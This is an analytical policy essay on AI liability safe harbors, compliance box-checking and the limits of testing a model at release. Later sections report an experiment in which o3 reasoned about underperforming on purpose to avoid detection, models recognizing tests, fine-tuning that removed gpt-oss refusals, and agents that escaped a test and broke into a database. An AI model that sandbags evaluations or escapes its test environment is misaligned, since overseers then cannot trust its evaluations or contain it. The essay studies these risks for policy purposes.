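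The size threshold also produced strange results. If an AI agent acting on its own broke into hospital systems and seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue the developer for negligence, but if it injured 100, none could. Ball suggested the opposite, that a developer should lose some or all of its protection once the damage passed a certain size. SB 3444 also would not have protected the developer in the earlier example of the clinic, where a criminal's attack injured only one patient.

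SB 3444 would have removed a powerful reason for developers to be careful, the prospect of losing all their assets, along with the victims' claim to a share of those assets, which they would prefer to nothing. One could still defend immunity for disasters on the ground that no company can pay for them anyway. A developer with $20 billion in assets loses everything whether the damage is $30 billion or $300 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster, though it still has $20 billion at stake in preventing either.

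### The other ways to qualify in Illinois

SB 3444 also exempted a new model from the publication requirements for protection if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated. A developer that made an honest mistake about a new model could therefore be immune without having published anything about it.

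A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by committing to the European Union's safety and security rules under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Such a developer could instead sign an agreement that let a federal agency study and evaluate its models and release information about the publicly available ones. The agency did not have to conclude that the models were safe.

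Finally, the Illinois act would have treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. If the California law was similar enough, Illinois would have given those developers immunity for work they had to do anyway. A safe harbor is supposed to encourage safety work that developers would otherwise skip, and this one might have encouraged very little. There was still a case for accepting one set of documents in several states, since duplicate paperwork makes nobody safer.

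The Illinois act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. It had no expiration date, so without such requirements the immunity would have continued indefinitely.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the end of SB 3444

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that the company supports "approaches like this" because they would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework.

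Anthropic announced its opposition to the bill in April 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since the bill preserved liability for recklessness and for smaller disasters. His description was more accurate for carelessness that led to a catastrophe.

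Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island write bills that increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". He told Munis that developers would meet a very weak requirement and receive nearly total protection from liability for extreme events. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), he argued that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm they cause. Someone with that view would also object to a well-drafted harbor, unless it started from strict liability, as Aguirre's does.

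Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, also thought the bill set the bar very low. She told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Her comparison assumes that courts would treat AI development as a highly dangerous activity. Only negligence clearly applies to developers at present, so SB 3444 would more likely have made victims prove recklessness instead of negligence. That higher burden of proof would still have decided the families' case in the pathogen example.

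In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," referring to the bill's central provision. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of her testimony. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

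The explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish a protocol or a report. It only made publication a condition for immunity, so without the immunity there would have been almost nothing left to support. According to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI acted on its new position by joining Anthropic in endorsing a bill that requires outside audits of large developers. Illinois lawmakers passed that bill, SB 315, later that month.

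SB 3444 made no further progress. The Senate extended its deadline four times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### Federal officials reject a shield

The same dispute reached Washington in September 2026, when several AI researchers and executives were publicly warning about AI's dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of admitting that they might destroy the world while asking the government to protect them from liability. "And we will not do that," he said in a CNBC interview quoted in Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). He described such a shield as "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

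Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, an AI company. He said developers could slow down whenever they wanted. He objected to the government taking over the companies' responsibility, but did not discuss a safe harbor that developers would earn through testing or certification. The administration later supported limiting regulatory liability to encourage companies to report incidents, which suggests that it does not reject every exchange of this kind.

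In early October, some members of Congress proposed more liability instead. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

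These proposals may be compatible with a safe harbor. Like the harsher default rules proposed by Aguirre and by Garcia and colleagues, they would let legislators offer developers less protection than SB 813 first did and still persuade them to join.

### Problems that better drafting could solve

Much of the criticism of SB 813 and SB 3444 concerns drafting choices that another bill could avoid. The fleet example depends on a defense that covered businesses using AI as well as its developers, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. Ball's harbor has neither feature. It would leave the fleet company fully exposed to a lawsuit. It would protect the developer only if the company's decision counted as misuse by someone else, and the family could overcome even that protection by proving gross negligence by the developer.

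Conditional protection does not require SB 3444's immunity for the largest disasters. The bill made a better exception than SB 813, for recklessness, but it let developers qualify by publishing a summary of their own when legislators could have required them to pass an independent test. SB 813 did require an outside body to find that developers had taken heightened care, but then excused nearly everything short of deliberate injury. A safe harbor that combined SB 813's outside examination with an exception for gross negligence would avoid the worst results of both bills.

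Critics can reply that such a safe harbor might never pass. The first draft of SB 813 came from an organization that hoped to certify developers, and SB 3444 apparently came from a developer. People who would benefit from a harbor have the most reason to write one, and they will tend to ask for generous protection and easy conditions. This is a reasonable prediction about first drafts, but California legislators removed SB 813's defense at its first hearing, and SB 3444 failed in Illinois within four months.

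Neither safe harbor took effect, so the bills don't show whether strict conditions would weaken once developers and certifiers began to apply them. But they are good evidence that a safe harbor can be a blanket shield from the day it becomes law, and that legislators sometimes recognize this.

### Problems that any harbor would have

The committee's point about the ceiling is harder to avoid. Suppose a certified developer is considering an extra test that its certifier doesn't require. The test costs $2 million and would prevent an expected $10 million of harm to other people, so it is well worth running. But a developer that considers only its legal costs will run the test only if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of that harm.

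| Share of the harm the developer would pay for | Savings from the test | Does the developer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent, if the courts work fairly well | $4 million | Yes |
| 5 percent, if victims seldom win | $500,000 | No |
| None, under a complete defense | $0 | No |

A complete defense removes the incentive to run the test if the courts work fairly well, but makes no difference if victims seldom win. Critics of safe harbors therefore have a stronger case if lawsuits already make developers more careful. Supporters can argue that lawsuits don't have this effect, but then it is harder to argue that lawsuits threaten to drive developers out of business. They can partly avoid this tension by saying that lawsuits are expensive but arbitrary, so developers pay a lot without learning which precautions would have saved them money.

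Supporters also answer that certifiers can raise their requirements. Fathom described certifiers as "dynamic institutions" that would adjust their oversight as the technology changed, and compared them with the board that sets American accounting standards. If the certifier later required the $2 million test, developers would have to run it or lose their protection. But a developer often knows things about its own model that no general standard covers, such as the outside tester's warning in the clinic example. Although a certifier could have required the company to investigate every such warning, it could not have listed them all in advance.

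A rebuttable presumption largely avoids the problem. The patient could still argue that a reasonable company would have run the extra test or investigated the warning, so the developer would still save money by taking those steps. The ceiling objection therefore applies to any safe harbor that defeats claims outright, including Ball's, but not to every form of conditional protection.

A developer's incentive not to look for dangers also depends on which kinds of fault remove its protection. The incentive is strongest when only intentional misconduct does, because a company cannot intend a harm it never imagined. It is still considerable when recklessness does too, since recklessness usually involves ignoring a known risk. It is weaker when gross negligence also removes the protection, because a developer that skips even basic tests may be grossly negligent for not looking.

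Ordinary negligence law can also discourage companies from investigating risks, or at least from writing down what they find, because a plaintiff may later obtain the documents. But it also holds companies liable for harm caused by their failure to make reasonable inquiries. The original SB 813 partly addressed the problem by requiring certifiers to plan how developers would disclose the risks they detected. A duty to disclose known risks does not by itself give anyone a reason to discover them, so a safe harbor also needs to specify how hard developers must look.

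The Consumer Attorneys' argument applies to every safe harbor, since courts can always consider whether a developer met a good standard. Supporters can answer that a developer with a good defense may still spend years and millions of dollars proving it, and may leave the market instead, as the suppliers of implant materials did. They can also argue that juries may misjudge a new technology. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that tort law can't yet be relied on because the norms of AI development are too new. Weil disputed this in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

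The answer about legal costs is the better one, but it supports a quick way to dismiss weak claims more than immunity for careless developers. Frazier's point is also a problem for safe harbors. If nobody yet knows what reasonable care in AI development looks like, certifiers don't know either, and a complete defense would make their early mistakes binding on everyone who was injured. A jury's mistake directly affects only the parties to one case, although other developers may change their behavior in response.

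Supporters' last argument is that few developers would submit to outside examination without a safe harbor. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of a reward. Legislators can also require audits, as Illinois has done. California's new law should eventually provide evidence, because it offers developers a voluntary examination with almost no legal benefit. If many developers pay for one anyway, it will be hard to argue that they need protection from lawsuits to agree to it.

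## Whether evaluation and disclosure conditions turn into box-checking

A liability harbor saves a developer much of the cost of a lawsuit only if a judge can tell quickly that the developer qualifies. A judge deciding whether a model was reasonably safe would need experts, internal documents and perhaps the trial that supporters of harbors want to avoid. Legislators therefore tend to choose conditions that are easy to verify, such as a published report, a completed test or a certificate. Under SB 3444, for example, developers could qualify by publishing a protocol and a report.

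A safety report is good evidence of care when only careful developers write one. Once the report protects its author from lawsuits, careless developers also have a reason to write one, and many can do so without changing their models. Victims suffer most if courts accept the report as proof of care without asking whether the testing behind it was any good. American employment law provides unusually detailed evidence that judges can start doing this even when no statute requires it.

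### How employers' procedures became evidence of fairness

Lauren Edelman, who taught law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, described how legal compliance can become box-checking. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but does not require employers to adopt particular procedures to prevent it. Employers responded by writing antidiscrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. Some of these measures worked, but many employers gave the new offices no real authority or ignored their own policies. Edelman called such measures symbolic because they signal attention to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination.

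Lawyers told employers that the procedures would protect them, then cited the procedures in court when employees sued. As the procedures became common, judges began to see them as a sign of a fair employer. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what counts as obeying it.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the account on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures. They counted a judge as deferring to a procedure if the judge treated it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Approving a procedure after examining it did not count as deference, even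 if the judge was wrong.

A New York case from 2000 shows how far a court can defer to an employer's policy. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

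Edelman and colleagues found that deference became more common over time. It was most likely when employees lacked clout and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Krieger, Best and Edelman reported in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that judges in the district courts, where federal cases begin, deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

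Krieger and colleagues also found that each procedure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee who otherwise had an even chance would have had about one chance in four. The drop was only slightly larger when a judge examined the procedure and found it adequate, and judges deferred to almost twice as many procedures as they examined and approved.

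These figures don't prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its grievance procedure to support the decision. Krieger and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the link held after they accounted for judges' politics and was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held when employers asked the court to end a case before trial, when judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favor. But the researchers did not measure whether the employers had discriminated, so their results don't show how many rulings were wrong.

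The judges in these cases were free to examine whether the procedures worked, and often chose not to. A safe harbor that gave immunity for publishing a report would remove that choice. The findings also cast some doubt on milder rules. Under a rebuttable presumption, or under California's new law on audits, the patient in the clinic example can still argue that the developer's testing was poor. But if judges find the testing hard to evaluate, they may rule for the developer before a jury hears the argument.

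### Procedures that are easy to copy

Krawiec, a law professor, made a broader version of this argument in 2003 in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. In many areas of American law, a company can reduce its liability by showing that it had an "effective" program for preventing misconduct. Krawiec argued that companies can easily copy the visible features of such a program, while courts struggle to tell whether it works, particularly after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can then keep the profits and still reduce its liability. Honest companies also lose, because they have to buy procedures they may not need in case a court later penalizes them for not having them.

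One of Krawiec's examples closely resembles a conditional safe harbor. In 1998 the Supreme Court created an affirmative defense for some employers whose supervisors harass staff. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. The Court never said a written policy would be enough, but according to Krawiec, many lower courts seemed to treat a policy and a complaint procedure as sufficient. In a 2002 case, an employer won after showing that it had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session.

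The Supreme Court required employers to show reasonable care, but within four years some judges were accepting much less, even though the wording of the defense had not changed. Critics of AI safe harbors predict the same kind of weakening. The employers' defense did not become automatic, however, because they also had to prove something about the employee's conduct.

Judges' leniency would matter less if the procedures worked. Krawiec found only three large studies of the compliance programs that federal sentencing guidelines recommend to companies, and none showed that the programs deter lawbreaking. One compared the ethics codes of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. Another found that the recommended programs did not reduce violations of workplace safety law, and that companies with more of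 these programs committed more deliberate and repeated violations.

The researchers suspected that some managers were using the programs as cover, though a company with a bad record also has more reason to adopt a program. Krawiec acknowledged that the evidence was sparse and mixed, and that most managers probably did want to prevent violations. Legislators have reason from her evidence not to assume that a procedure works, but it can't show that safety tests for AI models would fail in the same way.

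### A harbor for forecasts

Congress created a safe harbor based on disclosure in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Shareholders may sue when a company misses a growth forecast, and Congress worried that these lawsuits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. The act protects a forecast if it comes with "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make actual results differ from it. A court can then usually dismiss the claim at the outset, without examining what the managers knew.

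Congress anticipated box-checking and wrote in its report on the act that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice" and that companies had to give substantive information about realistic risks. But Congress did not define "meaningful", so judges had to decide how much to require. In 1998, in a case against the drug company Ivax, a trial court held that a warning could be meaningful even if it left out the risk that eventually came about. The court wrote that requiring a warning of every such risk would "effectively eviscerate the safe harbor", as quoted in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. However, a company gains no protection by warning that something might happen when it knows it is already happening, as the law firm Pillsbury explained in *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful*.

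A federal appeals court took a stricter view of stale warnings in Asher v. Baxter International, decided in 2004. Baxter, a medical products company, had forecast strong growth, and its share price fell sharply when its results disappointed investors. Investors sued, alleging that Baxter had known of problems its standard warnings did not mention. The trial court dismissed the case under the safe harbor, but the appeals court reversed, noting that Baxter's "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". It held that nobody could tell whether Baxter had disclosed the risks it considered most important until the investors had seen its internal documents. It did not find that the warnings were inadequate.

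### Whether companies wrote better warnings

In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) found that the companies with the most to fear from lawsuits wrote substantive warnings and revised them from year to year, which suggests that the harbor did more than encourage box-checking. They estimated each company's risk of a securities class action, then compared the 1996 to 2010 annual reports of 181 high-risk companies with those of 112 others. Until 2005, companies chose whether to publish these warnings, and the harbor gave them a reason to do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then made the warnings mandatory for most public companies.

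To detect copying, Nelson and Pritchard broke each warning into overlapping sequences of three words. They divided the number of sequences that appeared in both of two successive years by the number that appeared in either year. Identical warnings score 1. If two years' warnings contain 1,000 different sequences between them and share 770, the score is 0.77. They also measured readability with the Fog index, which rises as sentences and words get longer.

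| Measure | Companies at high risk of a lawsuit | Companies at low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 265 words in 1996, rising to 6,602 in 2010 | Never above 600 words while warnings were voluntary |
| Median similarity to the previous year | About 0.61 | About 0.77 |
| Readability while warnings were voluntary | Easier to read | Harder to read |

The high-risk companies' warnings also contained useful information. When disclosure was voluntary, longer warnings from these companies were followed by larger swings in their share prices over the next year, even after Nelson and Pritchard controlled for other factors. They found no such pattern for low-risk companies. This is the best evidence against the claim that a disclosure condition always becomes a formality.

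Nelson and Pritchard's evidence has two limits. They compared only companies with access to the safe harbor, so they could not measure what those companies would have written without it. And even the high-risk companies repeated much of their text. When companies' exposure to lawsuits increased, their warnings got longer, but there was no sign that they became more original or easier to read.

Companies with a low risk of being sued improved their warnings only when the SEC required it. A voluntary safe harbor for AI might likewise have little effect on developers that don't expect anyone to sue them successfully.

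Courts may also favor long, vague warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which judges had ruled on a company's warnings between 2006 and 2015. Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were longer, and less likely to reject those that named fewer specific people, places, dates and amounts. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in length reduced the estimated probability of rejection by 7.6 percent, and the same increase in vagueness reduced it by 13.7 percent. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by noting that its warnings were specific and ran to more than eight pages.

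Judges most often rejected warnings because they omitted an important risk, and a vague warning covers more risks. That would explain why judges accepted vaguer warnings more often, although those warnings may also have been better in ways the researchers did not measure. Stock industry phrases made no significant difference to judges, but the SEC was slightly less likely to question warnings that resembled those of a company's peers. The RISE Act would similarly measure developers' model cards against those of their peers, so a court might accept an uninformative card if it resembled the others.

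The two studies are compatible, because companies that fear lawsuits may update their warnings more often than others and still gain from keeping them vague. Neither study shows that the safe harbor for forecasts protects everyone, since judges reject some warnings, which makes dismissal of the lawsuit less likely.

The favorable evidence applies to some AI proposals better than others. Investors want information, so a fuller warning serves at least part of the condition's purpose. Doctors could likewise use the RISE Act's documentation to learn when not to rely on a product. But a hospital gains little from a clear and honest report that a model can help criminals attack it, unless the report leads the developer to fix the model or helps the hospital prepare.

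### Tests that developers can train for

An AI developer can also box-check in a way an employer can't, by training its model to pass the required test. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that testing for broad requirements, such as fairness and robustness, means first turning them into metrics. Each metric captures only part of the requirement. Specification overfitting occurs when developers improve the metric at the expense of the requirement or the system's general performance.

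Suppose a safe harbor requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of 1,000 listed requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer trains the model on the list, and its refusal rate rises from 70 to 99 percent. When people reword the same requests, the model refuses only 72 percent. The developer has passed the test, but the model is hardly any safer. A certifier could keep the list secret and change it often, but developers would then find it harder to predict whether they would qualify.

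Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 research papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured such additional requirements. Researchers tried to improve the score in 62 of them, but only 48 papers examined how the attempt affected other measures. Most gave no advice on how developers should use the scores. The survey suggests that a certifier would find little established guidance on preventing overfitting, though it covers academic research and doesn't show that companies manipulate safety tests.

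The European Union's AI Act already relies heavily on technical standards. Regulators presume that a system that meets the official standards also meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless someone shows otherwise. Roth and colleagues expected this presumption to make it much harder for an injured person to prove that a compliant product was defective. A weak standard could therefore limit liability in Europe even without a formal safe harbor.

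Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about documentation. They argue that AI developers could improve safety and reduce their own liability by documenting their risk management thoroughly. They draw lessons from nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel. In aviation, software makers keep detailed records that regulators can audit.

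They also recognize the danger of empty compliance. They write that before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's system for governing nuclear power followed formal procedures while allowing serious safety problems to persist. They want AI developers to document how they look for new risks, as well as whether they followed the rules. This is a sensible improvement on a checklist. But aviation regulators can inspect the records and punish violations, so the aviation example supports documentation backed by enforcement more than documentation in exchange for immunity.

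No leading AI developer has yet published its safety documents in return for liability protection, so their conduct can't show whether such protection makes the documents worse. But outsiders already struggle to check developers' safety claims. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' practices as often highly opaque, which leaves the companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, to verify most of these claims. OpenAI and other companies have also been late to disclose incidents. A judge deciding an early request for dismissal might see only the published report, and could easily accept one that rested on poor testing.

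### Demanding adequate testing or better results

Supporters of safe harbors can reply that legislators could demand more than paperwork. They could require a model to achieve a certain result, or require the developer's testing to be good enough to reveal serious dangers.

| Condition | Example | How a court would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer publishes a safety report | Read the report | A poor report may qualify |
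| Procedure | The developer runs a listed set of tests | Confirm that it ran them | The tests may miss the danger |
| Result | The model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests in a set test | Compare the score with the threshold | The developer may train for the test |
| Adequacy | The testing is good enough to reveal serious dangers | Hear experts and examine internal documents | Nobody knows the answer until late in the case |

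Employment law offers some support for conditions based on results. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers promoted more women and minority managers after agreeing to specific goals and timetables for which a federal agency held them accountable. Diversity training and networking programs did little. But a regulator can count managers every year, and catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to show how well a developer is preventing them. A condition based on results for AI would usually have to rely on a substitute measure, such as a refusal rate, and developers could overfit to it.

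Requiring evaluations and disclosures to be adequate makes box-checking harder, but it also removes much of the legal certainty that makes a safe harbor valuable. The law firm Paul, Weiss raised this objection to a securities ruling that asked whether a company's warnings reflected what it knew. A judge can often decide from the documents alone whether a company listed some important risks. But investors usually need internal records to find out what the company knew, so the company has to pay for a long exchange of evidence even if it did nothing wrong.

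Suppose 20 people a year sue a developer. If getting each case dismissed at the outset costs $200,000, the developer spends $4 million a year on lawsuits. If each case requires $3 million of document searches and expert reports, it spends $60 million, even if it wins every case. A condition that requires adequate testing may also lead to much the same trial as an ordinary negligence claim, with both sides arguing over what a careful developer would have done. The developer would then have little reason to pay for certification.

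A certifier could judge adequacy before release. This would restore some certainty if courts accepted its decision, but the public would then depend on the quality of its audit. Legislators could also borrow a narrower rule from the safe harbor for forecasts and deny protection to a developer that knew of a specific danger and did nothing about it. In the clinic example, the company would lose protection for ignoring the outside tester's warning, but the patient would still need a way to discover the warning. If the law let every injured person search a developer's files for such a warning, even a developer that had never received one would have to pay for the search.

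## Whether testing at release can vouch for a model that changes afterwards

Even a certifier that examines a developer's testing closely judges the model only as it stood at release. The model may later become more capable without any action by the developer, because other people train it further, connect it to better software or let it compute for longer. It may also have abilities that the testers missed. A developer whose protection depends only on tests at release keeps that protection even after people learn that the tests were wrong.

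### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by rewording its instructions or giving it tools. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to reduce this danger.

Attackers can keep improving their methods after the testers have finished. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can take little computing power. With the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and no outside help, the researchers raised an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent relative to its starting point. A 40 percent increase would take an agent from 50 solved exercises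 to 70.

Testers can also miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average but all 32 in one of its ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who ran the exercise once would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no complete attack, and one who ran it five times would still have a 59 percent chance. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

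### More computation and better agent software

Many models give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer. Testers limit this work by setting a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six advanced models much larger budgets than testers normally allow.

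| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
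| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied greatly from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In the table, a larger budget sometimes makes almost no difference, but it seems to help with hacking. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In separate tests, AISI found that models solved about 8 percent of its hacking tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

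Ordinary criminals can afford such budgets. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Newer models also tend to make better use of a large budget, so a developer that tests with the same limit each year may underestimate its models by a growing margin.

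Agent software, often called a scaffold, lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching agent software changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, by up to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even if a developer tests its model with the best agent software available at release, it can't measure how the model will perform with software written later.

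Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such improvements make testing before release a less reliable basis for regulation. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which itself tests models before releasing them. They point out that building agent software costs little compared with training a model, and that once somebody publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. Some users also have resources that developers lack. A government, for instance, could combine a model with classified data about software flaws that no developer could have included in its tests.

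Goemans and colleagues also discuss the main objection to their argument, that the underlying model still limits what better software can achieve. Many of the most impressive demonstrations used the best models then available, so a weak model may remain fairly harmless whatever people build around it. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people will be able to use them to reach a dangerous level. The objection is a good reason to trust release tests for models that fall far below a dangerous level, but the tests are much less reassuring for a model that only just passes.

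### What OpenAI found by modifying its own model

Further training by other people is the change that matters most for open-weight models, and OpenAI tried to anticipate it when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained copies of gpt-oss before the release to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million.

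One test consisted of questions about how to create a biological threat. The release version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it hardly ever refused and scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent. A developer that tested only the release version would have reported a score of zero.

The other results were more reassuring. OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model. Further training barely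 improved its hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either area even after this training. The study is good evidence that a developer can test for some later changes before releasing a model. The testing was also much more demanding than the bills in California and Illinois required, and a small developer might not be able to afford it.

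But the study estimated the worst case using the methods of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their agent software fairly simple, and that attackers might gain more by restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared the modified gpt-oss with unmodified versions of rival open-weight models, which understated what those rivals could do. They warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious danger. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack. The exercises differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but o3 was clearly a dated benchmark for hacking by then.

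Further training can also make a model worse unintentionally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research on models that developers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A business that adapted a certified model in this way could repeat those tests without detecting the problem.

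### Models that recognize a test

Release tests are also unreliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test questions as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers call deliberate or apparent underperformance on a test sandbagging.

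In one such experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from a test of dangerous capabilities after researchers told it that a high score might lead developers to remove the capability. Its written reasoning included the possibilities that this was a test and that it should do badly on purpose to avoid detection. The researchers designed the experiment to provoke such behavior, so it does not show how often models hide their abilities in ordinary testing.

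Running more tests may not solve this problem. If three tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 0.8 percent chance that all three will miss it. But if the model recognizes all three tests and underperforms on each, the chance could be close to 100 percent. A certifier that assumed independence would then be badly overconfident. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have developed tests to detect and reduce such behavior, but that in early results these tests have not eliminated it.

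### How a small quarterly risk adds up

An invented example illustrates how quickly a release test can become outdated. A developer's tests leave a 5 percent chance that its model has a dangerous capability they missed. In each later quarter, there is a 3 percent chance that someone will give a previously safe model such a capability, perhaps by writing better agent software. The model is still safe after twelve quarters only if it lacked the capability at release and no one has added it since. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.97^12, or about 66 percent, which leaves about a 34 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A safe harbor fixed at release would still protect the developer as if that chance were 5 percent.

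| Added chance per quarter | Total after one year | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 16 percent |
| 3 percent | 16 percent | 34 percent |
| 5 percent | 23 percent | 49 percent |
| 10 percent | 38 percent | 73 percent |

Even if tests at release never missed anything, the three-year total in the 3 percent case would fall only from 34 to 31 percent. The quarterly figure matters far more, and it is the one developers know least about. Goemans and colleagues want researchers to measure and forecast these later gains, but they consider gains from new agent software harder to predict than gains from extra computation.

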